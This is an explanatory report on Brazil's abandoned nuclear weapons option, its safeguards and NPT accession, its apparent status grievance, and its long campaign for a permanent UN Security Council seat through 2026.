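# Brazil's pursuit of international status after giving up its nuclear weapons programme

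## What Brazil gave up and what a status grievance is

Brazil is the largest state in Latin America and one of just over a dozen countries that can enrich uranium. In the late 1970s, under military rule, its armed forces began a secret nuclear programme that could in time have led to a bomb. Civilian governments closed off that possibility between 1990 and 1998, in steps that this report calls Brazil's renunciation. The last step was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

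Brazil has resisted the rank that the treaty gave it. Its governments have sought a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, refused the Additional Protocol (a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access), continued to develop a nuclear-powered submarine and, in 2010, joined Turkey in brokering the Tehran Declaration, a deal over Iran's uranium. Scholars of international relations often attribute this conduct to a concern for status, but Brazilian officials seldom use the word and speak instead of equality and non-discrimination. The disagreement matters beyond Brazil because most states are now also outside the small group that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

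### Two classes of state

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. Any other country that joins must promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. H-Diplo's *Roundtable Review 15-25 on Kaplow, Signing Away the Bomb* lists five states that remain outside the treaty: India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan. All but South Sudan have nuclear arsenals, but the treaty has no way to admit them as nuclear-weapon states.

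The treaty's group of five recognised nuclear powers is permanently closed, and no amount of growth or good conduct can get another country into it. Critics have therefore long described the treaty as dividing countries into nuclear "haves" and "have nots", a description Kassenova (2016) repeats in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*. The same five countries also hold the permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra (2018) argue in *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* that the victors of the Second World War shared out these seats in 1945, before most of them had any nuclear weapons, so it is a mistake to infer, as people often do, that a country needs the bomb to get a seat.

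In practice, the treaty polices nuclear material. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Ignoring losses, removing 800 uranium-238 atoms from the original thousand raises that share to 3.5 per cent, roughly the grade for a power reactor. Removing another 165 raises it to 20 per cent, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium, and removing 27 more brings it close to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already done more than four fifths of the sorting needed for weapons-grade uranium. A country that masters enrichment for peaceful reasons is most of the way to a bomb, so outsiders have to judge its intentions from other evidence.

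Safeguards provide part of that evidence. They are accounting checks and inspections that aim to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The state declares what it holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure samples, install seals and cameras, and compare the state's records with its stock. The value of safeguards as evidence depends on what they cover. Until the 1990s, Brazil accepted them only on facilities and material it had obtained through foreign cooperation. They did not cover anything its engineers built on their own, and Goldemberg and colleagues point out that the secret programme broke no agreement that bound Brazil at the time.

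### The parallel programme

Foreign governments repeatedly obstructed Brazil's early efforts to acquire nuclear technology. In 1953 Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who directed Brazil's National Research Council, went to West Germany to buy experimental centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. The United States blocked the deal (Cirincione 2004, *A Brief History of the Brazilian Nuclear Program*). Some centrifuges later reached São Paulo, where they sat behind locked doors for years. The American company Westinghouse supplied Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, as a finished unit, and Brazilian scientists and officers complained that nobody would learn much from it.

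In 1975 the military president, Ernesto Geisel, signed what the press called the deal of the century. West Germany would help Brazil build eight large reactors by 1990, at a cost of $10 billion, along with plants for the entire fuel cycle, including enrichment. All of it would be under unusually strict safeguards, but the United States still worked against the deal. According to Goldemberg and colleagues, the United States vetoed the transfer of centrifuges, so the Germans offered an untested "jet-nozzle" method that never succeeded, and the Carter administration then cancelled its guarantee to supply fuel for Angra 1. Geisel had meanwhile told his National Security Council that the government did not intend to build nuclear weapons but should leave the option open.

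The commanders of the three services concluded that imported reactors would never bring independence. From 1979 each ran its own project outside international safeguards, and Brazilians came to call these projects the "parallel programme". The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers. The army planned a graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, which, like enriched uranium, can be used in a bomb. The navy worked with a nuclear research institute in São Paulo to build centrifuges, whose official purpose was to supply fuel for a small submarine reactor. Only the navy made much progress, and by the end of the 1980s it had enriched uranium to 20 per cent and begun the first part of an industrial-scale plant at its Aramar centre in Iperó, São Paulo state.

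Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, attributes the three-way split to the services fighting one another for money in a tight budget, though it looks like a deliberate strategy of trying several routes to the same end. The account draws on newly declassified papers and interviews with participants.

### How the renunciation happened

Secrecy began to fail before the policy changed. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force might have a nuclear test site at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which the government denied until 1990. But in September 1987 President José Sarney, the first civilian president after two decades of military rule, announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. He had first told Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, in a personal letter, in return for the advance notice Argentina had given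 Brazil of its own enrichment announcement in 1983. Sarney had already visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, until then closed to the public, in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited Aramar in April 1988. Spektor finds that this cooperation had begun around 1980, under the generals, and owed a good deal to a shared dislike of American non-proliferation policy.

The Constitution of 1988 added a legal requirement that all nuclear activity in Brazil serve peaceful purposes and have the approval of Congress. This was less of a barrier than it sounds, because Brazilian governments had always maintained that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, for instance to dig a canal, and a device that can do this is physically a bomb.

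On 17 September 1990, six months into his presidency, Fernando Collor de Mello went to Cachimbo and threw two shovels of lime into a 300-metre-deep shaft that the air force had apparently dug for an underground nuclear test. A week later he told the UN General Assembly that Brazil rejected any nuclear test explosion, even for peaceful purposes. Cirincione notes that no Brazilian president had said so before. In 1993 Othon Pinheiro da Silva, the admiral in charge of Aramar, said his centre would not enrich uranium above 20 per cent and called this a political decision.

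In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which they inspect each other's nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets Brazil, Federative Republic of*, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement on 13 December 1991, and it entered into force on 4 March 1994. This agreement also put all nuclear material in both countries under international safeguards. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, took effect for Brazil in May 1994. By then Brazil had accepted nearly every practical duty of an NPT member without joining the NPT, which it and Argentina had rejected for two decades as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

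Brazil joined the NPT in September 1998 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The government gave two reasons for its change of mind in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's NPT review conference: the end of the Cold War had eased international tension, and the treaty had become the main instrument in its field after members adopted a stronger process for reviewing its implementation in 1995. It added that Brazil had joined to press for the complete elimination of nuclear arsenals, which it considered the only way to correct the treaty's "built-in asymmetry" between nuclear-weapon states and other members. Congress had approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would disarm. Also in 1998, Brazil helped found the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that, according to the political science blog The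 Loop, publicly denounced the nuclear powers for complacency about disarmament.

Historians add motives that an official report would leave out. Brazil had runaway inflation and could not afford a nuclear programme, and finance ministries in both Brazil and Argentina thought that such programmes scared off investors. New civilian presidents wanted to bring the military under control. The United States had put Brazil on a list of suspect countries and blocked the delivery of fast computers to Petrobras, the state oil company, and to Brazil's space institute and universities. Status was also part of the argument. José Goldemberg, a physicist who served in Collor's government, maintained in 1991 that the way into the First World was to overcome underdevelopment, and that nuclear weapons had nothing to do with it. He was making a case for renunciation, and also arguing about which group of countries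 Brazil should want to join and what it had to do to get in.

### Was there ever a decision to build a bomb?

Much of the older literature describes a "rollback", in which Brazil set out to build nuclear weapons, changed its mind, and kept enrichment and the submarine as a hedge. *The evolution of Brazil's nuclear intentions* (Spektor, 2017) challenges that account and offers a more qualified one based on archival evidence. Both sides accept that the programme existed, was secret and was under military control, but they disagree about Brazil's intentions.

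The strongest evidence that Brazil sought a bomb is the shaft, the army's choice of reactor and a secret document from November 1984. A navy that wanted a submarine reactor had no use for the shaft. The document, signed by General Danilo Venturini, then secretary of the National Security Council, defined the production of nuclear explosives as one aim of the parallel programme. The president later formally approved it. Venturini told *Folha* in 1995 that the explosives were for engineering works. The document did call them peaceful, but given the physics, that label is very little evidence against a bomb.

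On the other side, Goldemberg and colleagues report that two decades of access to confidential papers have produced no evidence that Brazil was producing nuclear weapons. They think it was developing dual-use technology that would have prepared it to build a device later. Goldemberg was a minister in the government that shut the programme down and is hardly a neutral witness, but others with less at stake reach similar conclusions. Cirincione, an American arms-control analyst, found that the government and the armed forces agreed only on acquiring the capacity to choose later, and he found nothing comparable to the dedicated programmes of Israel, Iraq or South Africa. Neither of the navy's enrichment plants is thought to have made weapons-grade uranium. Spektor found that some officers wanted a weapons programme some day, but they never dominated. The navy, the only service that actively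 argued against weapons, won the struggle for resources. Wrobel's 1991 thesis, *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, had already concluded that the nuclear effort came neither from an arms race with Argentina nor from a clear project to build a bomb.

The historian Carlo Patti argues in *Brazil in the Global Nuclear Order* that foreign restrictions, above all American ones, partly explain why Brazil pursued its nuclear work in secret. He draws on 12 years of archival research in eight countries, according to a reviewer in Connections. If he is right, the secrecy is weak evidence of a weapons plan, because a country that wanted only reactor fuel would also have had reason to hide its work if its suppliers kept withdrawing under American pressure.

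The fairest conclusion is that Brazil pursued the option of building a bomb but never decided to build one. The 1984 document makes it hard to argue that Brazil did less than this. It may have done more, since Spektor describes the surviving documents on the programme as scarce, and a decision taken by a few generals might have left no trace. But the difference between an option and a bomb matters for everything that came later. South Africa gave up finished weapons, whereas Brazil gave up an underground shaft, a right to set off "peaceful" explosions and the freedom to keep inspectors away from its home-built plants. Brazilians who believe that their country surrendered a bomb and got nothing for it therefore overestimate what it gave up.

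### What Brazil kept

After the renunciation, Brazil kept the two most valuable products of the parallel programme, uranium enrichment and naval propulsion. It promised to make only low-enriched uranium, and enrichment grew from a naval laboratory into an industrial plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Naval propulsion survived because Brazil insisted on it. In the talks of the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina gave up peaceful nuclear explosions but wanted an explicit right to nuclear propulsion, and the Quadripartite Agreement provides special procedures for submarine fuel.

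Neither activity is hidden any longer. In 2015 Brazil counted 25 nuclear facilities, all under safeguards, including two enrichment sites on military premises. The IAEA and ABACC carried out about 60 inspections a year. Brazil withheld any commitment beyond the ordinary ones, and in early 2026 the IAEA's list of agreements in force with Brazil still contained no Additional Protocol.

Goldemberg and colleagues found that, among the world's ten largest economies, only Brazil had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle while neither owning nuclear weapons nor relying on an ally's. Germany and Japan also have no nuclear weapons of their own, but they rely on American ones for protection. Brazil's position can be seen as either exemplary or anomalous, and its diplomats have argued for thirty years that it is exemplary.

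### Status and grievance

A state's status is its rank, or its membership in a valued group, as other states recognise it. A country can build a reactor or a navy on its own, but it can't give itself status, because status consists of what others believe and how they act on those beliefs. A status grievance is a lasting complaint that others rank a state below what it believes it deserves. Low status alone doesn't create a grievance, since many small states have little status and no complaint about it.

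Many scholars attribute such a grievance to Brazil. *Striving for Seriousness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Brazilian foreign policy to a sense of exclusion from the order built after 1945, in which Brazil did not receive the place it expected despite having fought on the winning side and seeing itself as a Western country. Wrobel writes that the Brazilian military saw mastering advanced technology as a step towards "upward international mobility". Cirincione lists international standing among the motives for the nuclear programme itself. Goldemberg and colleagues disagree, writing that no South American country has any pretension to global power.

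Brazil's official language on nuclear weapons seems to call for equality rather than status. The 2015 report describes the weapons as the support of an "unjust and discriminatory international order" and asks the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. It does not ask that Brazil be allowed to join them. A state that wants equality should be content if the privilege disappears for everyone, while a state that wants status should be content to gain the privilege itself, even if most others remain without it. Brazil's stated demand fits the first description. But a government that cannot hope to gain a privilege may find it convenient to call for its abolition, so words alone won't decide the matter, and it helps to look at Brazil's behaviour where it could gain a higher rank.

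### Measuring the gap

Establishing a grievance requires knowing what Brazilians think their country is due and what others grant it. Surveys are the best guide to Brazilian expectations. The late political scientist Amaury de Souza surveyed Brazil's "foreign policy community" in 2001 and 2008 for CEBRI, a research centre on international relations. Its members came from the executive, Congress, business and labour associations, universities and the press, and the 2001 survey included 149 of them. A team at the University of São Paulo then surveyed 200 political and social leaders and 2,400 members of the urban public in late 2010 and 2011. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A Taste for Diplomacy* (2013) reports that the share of the elite that expected Brazil's world role to grow over the next ten years rose from 74 per cent in 2001 to 85 per cent in 2008 and 97 per cent in 2010.

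These figures show high expectations for Brazil's future, but a person can expect a country to rise without thinking that anyone is holding it down. In the last survey 85 per cent of the elite were also satisfied with Brazil's ability to act independently abroad, which does not suggest a sense of grievance. Maria Hermínia Tavares de Almeida, who led the São Paulo team, thought the enthusiasm exaggerated, and 2010 was the peak of an economic boom. Still, high expectations made later disappointment possible. These expectations were held mainly by the elite, and any status grievance in Brazil is likewise limited to a small number of people. In the elite 91 per cent took an interest in foreign affairs, while only 22 per cent of the public were interested and informed, and 88 per cent of the public had never left the country.

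Between late 2018 and early 2019, the researcher Daniel Buarque interviewed 94 diplomats, politicians, scholars, journalists and businesspeople from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the countries whose recognition counts most. Buarque analysed 60 of the interviews closely, twelve from each country. The interviewees knew little about Brazil, and much of what they knew was stereotype. *Brazil Is Not (Perceived as) a Serious Country* (Buarque, 2019) describes a gap between that kind of image and Brazil's old ambition to be a relevant player. Buarque chose the interviewees for the information they could give, so their answers cannot show what percentage of any wider group holds these views. The timing may also have affected the answers, because Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right politician hostile to much of Brazil's diplomatic tradition, had just won the presidency, and many interviewees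 expected that to hurt Brazil's standing.

Embassies offer a measure of recognition that does not rely on interviews. They are expensive, so a government that opens one shows that it takes the host country seriously. In *Grading greatness*, Røren and Beaumont (2018) compared the diplomatic representation that each of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) received with its wealth. India received about as much recognition as expected for its economy. China's recognition grew along with its economy, and South Africa's rose well above the expected level after apartheid. Brazil fell further short than any of the others, especially since its return to democracy in the 1980s.

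A made-up example shows how such a gap works. In the figures that Goldemberg and colleagues used, Brazil had the world's seventh-largest economy in 2017, after adjustment for price levels. Suppose that it ranked only 20th by the number of foreign embassies in its capital. Then

status gap = rank in recognition − rank in resources = 20 − 7 = 13 places.

If resources were measured by military strength instead, and Brazil ranked 15th, the gap would shrink to 5 places, even though no embassy had opened or closed. A deep recession that pushed the economy down to 12th would also cut the original gap, to 8, without improving anyone's opinion of Brazil. The size of the gap also depends on which resources one believes should earn rank. Brazilians who point to territory, population and output will see a large injustice, while a general in Moscow or Washington who counts warheads and aircraft carriers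 will see hardly any.

The embassy figures show that Russia receives more recognition than its wealth would suggest, but Røren and Beaumont still class it as dissatisfied. A measured gap in recognition is therefore distinct from a felt grievance, and neither proves the other. In Brazil the two coincide. Its elite has high expectations but gets little attention from foreign counterparts, and the country has fewer embassies than its income would suggest. This makes a status grievance plausible, but does not show that the grievance caused any particular decision.

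### Other explanations for the same conduct

At least four other motives could have produced what Brazil did, and each would leave different traces.

Technological autonomy is the most serious alternative to status as an explanation. Brazil lost its centrifuges in the 1950s, its German enrichment technology and American reactor fuel in the 1970s, and its computers in the 1980s, so it has practical grounds to distrust any rule that lets others decide what it may own. Kassenova concludes that, despite the talk of disarmament, Brazil and Argentina worry more about losing access to technology because of richer countries' non-proliferation goals. If autonomy drives Brazil, it should fight hardest over rules that affect supply and know-how, and care little for honours that bring neither. But the two motives overlap. The officers Wrobel describes wanted technology partly for the rank it would bring,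 and in such a case no document will separate the two.

Commercial secrecy is a narrower claim. Brazil says it developed its centrifuges at home and has a right to protect proprietary information. If this is its real reason for refusing inspectors access, it should withhold little beyond the machines and should accept an inspection method that keeps their designs hidden.

The navy's institutional interest could explain the project without any theory of Brazil's place in the world. The navy won the contest for nuclear money, and a service that owns a large programme will defend it under any government with whatever argument is current, including prestige. If this explanation is right, the project should advance or stall with the navy's budget and influence, regardless of what foreigners think of Brazil.

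If domestic politics explains Brazil's pursuit of status, that pursuit should vary between presidents even when the country's international rank stays the same, because an unchanged rank can't explain a change in policy. Sarney and Collor used nuclear openness to assert civilian control over the military, and later presidents have differed widely in how much they wanted a larger international role. Rivalry within the elite is a more likely mechanism than competition for votes, since Tavares de Almeida reports that foreign policy has no electoral effect in Brazil.

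If Brazil is seeking status, one would expect it to make real sacrifices for recognition that brings no material return, to prefer visible marks of membership over less visible gains, and to resent most the privileges of countries it regards as its equals.

Brazil sought other marks of rank before it gave up the weapons option, so renunciation cannot have created that ambition. It sought a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations in the 1920s and on the UN Security Council in 1945, and failed both times. The navy was working on nuclear submarine propulsion from 1979, eleven years before Collor went to Cachimbo. Renunciation may have made both the seat and the submarine more important to Brazil, since after 1990 the submarine was its only remaining military use of nuclear energy. Renunciation could also have played some part in Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol, whose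 model text dates from 1997, and in the Tehran Declaration of 2010, since both came later.

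## The campaign for a permanent Security Council seat

### Two early refusals

Brazil first sought a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, and left the League after failing to get one. It had entered the First World War on the Allied side in 1917, helped to found the League and repeatedly won election to the Council. Because the United States never joined, Brazil argued that a permanent seat should go to the Americas, which in practice meant Brazil. In October 1925 the Locarno agreements opened the way for Germany to enter the League with a permanent seat. New permanent seats required a unanimous Council vote, and in March 1926 Brazil's delegate, Afrânio de Melo Franco, announced that he would vote against Germany's seat unless Brazil got one too. Other Latin American delegations asked him to give way, but he refused on instructions from President Artur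 Bernardes. Brazil gave notice of withdrawal in June, and Germany took its seat in September.

This is hard to explain as a search for influence. The Council worked by unanimity, so Brazil could already block decisions from its elected seat, as it had just shown. It gave up that seat because it could not have the title of permanent member. Domestic politics also played a part. Bernardes governed for most of his term under a state of siege, faced revolts by young army officers, and badly wanted a success abroad.

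Brazil was refused a permanent seat for a second time during the founding of the United Nations. In August 1944 American, British and Soviet delegates met at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, to draft what became the UN Charter. President Franklin Roosevelt suggested a sixth permanent seat for Brazil, which had let the United States use air bases on its north-eastern coast and was sending about 25,000 soldiers to fight in Italy. The British and the Soviets objected, partly because they expected Brazil to vote with the United States. Roosevelt's own advisers also disliked the idea, and he agreed not to press it. He died in April 1945, less than two weeks before the San Francisco conference that completed the Charter. Brazil's delegates argued there for a permanent Latin American seat but won little support, even from other Latin American countries.

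Roosevelt suggested a permanent seat for Brazil but never promised one, and the main case for it was Brazil's usefulness to the United States. It is therefore too strong to say, as Brazilians sometimes do, that their country was cheated of a seat in 1945. Brazil received one of the first elected seats in January 1946.

President Sarney opened the modern campaign in September 1989, a year before Brazil began giving up its nuclear weapons programme, when he proposed a new class of permanent members without the veto to the General Assembly. Celso Amorim, foreign minister in 1993 and 1994, turned Sarney's idea into a Brazilian candidacy. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso (1995–2002) kept the candidacy but played it down. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who governed from 2003 to 2010 and returned to office in 2023, brought Amorim back and made the seat a central aim.

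### Changing the Charter

Article 23 of the UN Charter names the five permanent members, so adding a sixth would require amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, or 129 of 193, must first vote for the amendment. Because the threshold is based on all members rather than those voting, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, must then ratify the amendment under their own constitutions. No permanent member has a veto in the Assembly, but any of them can block the amendment by not ratifying it. In the United States, ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

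In *Speech by President Lula*, Lula da Silva (2024) told the General Assembly that members had approved only four amendments to the UN Charter, all between 1965 and 1973, while the UN had grown from 51 countries to 193. The most relevant of the four enlarged the Security Council from 11 seats to 15. The Assembly passed it in December 1963 with 97 votes, but China (then represented by the government in Taiwan) was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against it and the United States and the United Kingdom abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified it within two years.

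Advocates of reform find this encouraging because it suggests that a permanent member may not want to be seen defying a large majority. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the 1963 amendment added four elected seats and no permanent ones.

### The vote that never came

Brazil's best chance came in 2005, the UN's sixtieth year. The previous December, a panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan had proposed two models for enlarging the Council. One added six permanent seats without a veto, and the other added eight renewable four-year seats but no permanent ones. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan had by then agreed to back one another's bids as the G4. On 6 July they submitted a draft resolution, A/59/L.64, based on the first model. Other states submitted two rival drafts within weeks.

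| | Permanent seats | Elected seats | Total | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council since 1965 | 5 | 10 | 15 | – |
| G4 draft | 11 | 14 | 25 | Not before a review 15 years later |
| African Union draft | 11 | 15 | 26 | Yes, at once |
| Uniting for Consensus draft | 5 | 20 | 25 | No new permanent members |

The G4 draft proposed six new permanent seats: two for Africa, two for Asia, one for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one for Western Europe and similar states. It did not name Brazil or any other country to fill them. The Assembly would first adopt the framework, then elect the new permanent members by secret ballot, then adopt the Charter amendment, and each step needed a two-thirds majority. Ratification would begin only after these steps. France co-sponsored the draft, as did Haiti, where Brazilian officers were commanding the UN's troops.

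Uniting for Consensus is a group of states that want more elected seats and no new permanent ones. Argentina, Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica co-sponsored its draft, along with Italy, Pakistan, South Korea and others. Argentina had long wanted any extra Latin American seat to rotate. A permanent Brazilian seat would permanently settle which country spoke for the region, and neither Argentina nor Mexico had agreed that it should be Brazil. *'Refém dos poderosos'* (Schanner, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Pedro Martins, a doctoral researcher in Rio de Janeiro, as saying that every G4 country has at least one regional rival opposed to its bid.

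The African Union's votes mattered most. Its draft differed from the G4's by adding one more elected seat and giving new permanent members the veto. African governments held as a matter of principle that new permanent members should have the veto as long as it existed. In late July, G4 and African foreign ministers met in London and seemed close to a joint text, but an African summit in Addis Ababa rejected the compromise in early August. Some African governments had reasons besides principle, since only two African countries could win permanent seats, and Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa all wanted one.

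The arithmetic shows how little room this left. The UN then had 191 members, so the G4 needed 128 votes. The African Union accounted for 52 of the members and Uniting for Consensus for 12. If both groups withheld their votes,

191 − 52 − 12 = 127,

one vote short, even with every other country in the world in favour. And not every other country was. China was determined to keep Japan out. The United States supported Japan but disliked so large an enlargement, and was willing to consider only "two or so" new permanent members. In August the Chinese and American ambassadors agreed to work together against the G4 draft. The G4 never put it to a vote, and it lapsed with the session in September. Brazil, Germany and India resubmitted it the following January, without Japan, and again no vote took place.

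Brazil's bid failed in 2005 at the first stage, among ordinary members, and some of its most determined opponents were its neighbours. Martins rightly stresses that the permanent five resist any dilution of their share of power, but they did not need to block ratification in this case.

### What Brazil did to earn support

Brazil's largest commitment in its campaign for a permanent seat was in Haiti. After President Jean-Bertrand Aristide lost power in February 2004, the Security Council created a stabilisation mission known by its French acronym, MINUSTAH, and Brazil agreed to command its troops. Brazilian generals led the force until the mission closed in October 2017, apart from brief interim commands, and about 37,000 Brazilian soldiers served there. This was a departure from Brazil's usual practice, as it had abstained ten years earlier when the Council authorised an American-led force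 to restore Aristide to office.

Officials described the new mission in Haiti as solidarity and spoke of "non-indifference", a deliberate amendment to Brazil's traditional doctrine of non-intervention. Most observers thought the Council seat was also a motive. Brazil wanted people to see that it could provide security as well as talk about it. In August 2004 the national football team, with Ronaldo and Ronaldinho, flew to Port-au-Prince to play Haiti, and Lula watched from the stands.

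The UN reimbursed only part of what Brazil spent on the mission. The January 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed 18 Brazilian soldiers. Human rights groups accused the force of killing civilians in raids on gangs in Cité Soleil, a slum in the capital. Nepalese peacekeepers in the mission introduced cholera, and the resulting epidemic killed around 10,000 Haitians. This ruined the mission's reputation, though Brazil's contingent was not to blame.

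In return for its role in the Haiti mission, Brazil received praise, Haiti's co-sponsorship in 2005 and some senior UN commands, including the force in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which General Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz took over in 2013. No permanent member that had been withholding support changed its position because of Haiti. The Brazilian army gained more from the mission than the diplomats did. Its officers acquired operational experience that they later used in Rio de Janeiro's favelas, and Santos Cruz and Augusto Heleno, the mission's first force commander, both joined Bolsonaro's cabinet in 2019.

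Lula's present government does not seem to think the exchange is worth repeating. Kenya led the new security force for Haiti that the Council authorised in October 2023, and Brazil sent no troops. Lula said in his 2026 speech to the General Assembly that Haiti's crisis continued to test the limits of the world's indifference, according to the translation in *Терпит неудачу* (2026), published by the Russian outlet ИноСМИ.

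Brazil also courted governments individually. Lula opened more than a dozen embassies in Africa in his first two terms and cancelled debts, including about $315 million owed by Mozambique. Brazilian mining, oil and construction companies were expanding in the same countries, so the whole effort cannot be attributed to the Council campaign. Brazil's recognition of China as a market economy in November 2004 was more clearly tied to the campaign. This status makes it harder to impose anti-dumping duties on cheap imports, and Brazilian industrialists protested at once. Among other things, the government hoped to gain Chinese goodwill on the Council question. Nine months later China was organising against the G4 draft, and Brazil never put the recognition fully into effect.

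Brazil has served eleven two-year terms on the Security Council, more than any country except Japan, which has served twelve. It won 182 votes in 2009 and 181 in 2021, well above the 129 required for a Charter amendment. These results are little evidence of support for a permanent seat. Latin American countries usually agree on their candidates beforehand, so Brazil ran without a rival, and a government that is happy to see Brazil on the Council for two years may not want it there permanently.

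### Washington's answers

The United States has not backed a permanent seat for Brazil as explicitly since Roosevelt suggested one in 1944. In the 1990s the Clinton administration supported permanent seats for Germany and Japan. On 8 November 2010 President Barack Obama told India's parliament that he looked forward to a reformed Council with India as a permanent member. His joint statement with Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff, in Brasília on 19 March 2011 recorded only his "appreciation" for Brazil's aspiration to a permanent seat.

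The comparison with India understandably stung. India had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the year Brazil joined the NPT, yet Brazil received the weaker wording. A Brazilian could easily conclude that countries earn respect by having the bomb rather than through good conduct.

But the other American choices do not fit this conclusion. The United States supported Germany and Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, and no American president has proposed a permanent seat for Pakistan, which has had them for decades. India had an advantage in 2010 because it was large and bordered China, which Washington wanted to balance. Brazil had also annoyed the Obama administration by voting against sanctions on Iran in June 2010. Its abstention on the use of force in Libya, two days before Obama's visit, is a weaker explanation because India abstained too.

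In September 2022 Joe Biden told the General Assembly that the United States supported permanent seats for countries in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean. This was an advance for the region, but he did not name a Latin American country, and Brazil and its neighbours disagree about which one should get a seat.

### The campaign in 2026

Brazil has support among the permanent five despite its lack of progress towards a seat. France and the United Kingdom have long endorsed it by name, and so has Russia. Brasil de Fato's *Russia backs Brazil for permanent UN Security Council seat* (2025) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Assembly in September 2025 that a permanent Brazilian seat would correct a "historical injustice". These endorsements commit the three governments to little while there is no amendment to ratify. Russia can please both Brazil and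 India by endorsing them, and leave other states to block the enlargement.

China words its support more cautiously. The declaration that BRICS leaders adopted in New Delhi on 12 September 2026 repeats Chinese and Russian support for the aspirations of Brazil and India to play a greater role in the UN, "including its Security Council". Jornal Já's *Cúpula do BRICS defende papel maior para o Brasil* (2026) notes that the text does not specifically mention permanent membership for Brazil. A greater role could mean a longer elected term or more committee work. The wording has changed little since the 2011 BRICS summit in Sanya, where China and Russia said that they understood and supported the aspiration of Brazil, India and South Africa to play a greater role in the UN. The 2026 version adds the reference to the Security Council and drops South Africa.

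Ten days after the New Delhi declaration, Lula opened the Assembly's general debate for the tenth time. He said that he was moved by indignation, that the UN's credibility had never been so low, and that all countries were hostages to the inaction of a Security Council that did not do its job (Portuguese text in Terra, *Confira o discurso de Lula na ONU na íntegra*, 2026). He recalled that Brazil had warned at the Assembly's first session, in 1946, that the veto would have serious consequences for the world. He called the veto the Charter's "original vice" and said it had given the great powers the privilege of folly. He then called on the leaders of the Council's member states to meet, and insisted that he was being a realist rather than an idealist (fuller Italian version in Globalist, *Lula all'Onu*, 2026).

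The passage criticises how the permanent members use their privilege but does not claim a share of it. Two years earlier, Lula had been more specific, asking for a comprehensive review of the Charter that would cover the Council's composition, its working methods and the veto. He described the absence of Latin America and Africa from the permanent seats as an "unacceptable echo of domination from the colonial past", and said he had no illusions about how hard such a reform would be.

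Member states have discussed Council reform in intergovernmental negotiations since 2009. These proceed by consensus, so a small group can prevent the drafting of a common text. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, promised to intensify the talks. It gave priority to Africa's claim and included Latin America among the other regions that deserve better representation. *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust*, the UN's official summary of a debate in the Assembly session that opened in September 2025, records delegates warning that the organisation had little time to repair its image. Delegates have given such warnings for thirty years, but they still do not agree on whether to add permanent members or which countries those should be.

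Brazil is still campaigning for a permanent seat. According to *ONU* (Vilela, 2026), a report for the state news agency, the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, planned to spend the whole week of the 2026 debate in New York and attend meetings of the G4 and the L69, a larger group of developing countries that also wants new permanent seats. According to O Dia's *A embaixadores, Lula defende eleição de latino-americana para ONU* (2026), Lula told foreign ambassadors in November that the great powers' inaction was a source of instability, and argued for a Latin American woman as the next secretary-general. Electing one would not require a Charter amendment, though any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate.

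### Influence, votes or rank

A permanent seat would bring some material influence, and one can make a rough estimate of how much. Brazil has sat on the Council for 22 of the 81 years from 1946 to 2026. Leave the veto aside and treat the Council as if it had always had 15 members. Brazil's average share of the votes has then been

22/81 × 1/15 ≈ 1.8 per cent.

Under the G4 draft, Brazil would have one vote in 25 every year, or 4 per cent, a little more than double its present share. It would also benefit from continuous access to the private consultations where members do most of the bargaining, and from having diplomats who know the files. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker estimated in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent while it holds an elected seat on the Council. Brazil is not a large aid recipient, however, so extra aid can hardly be its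 motive.

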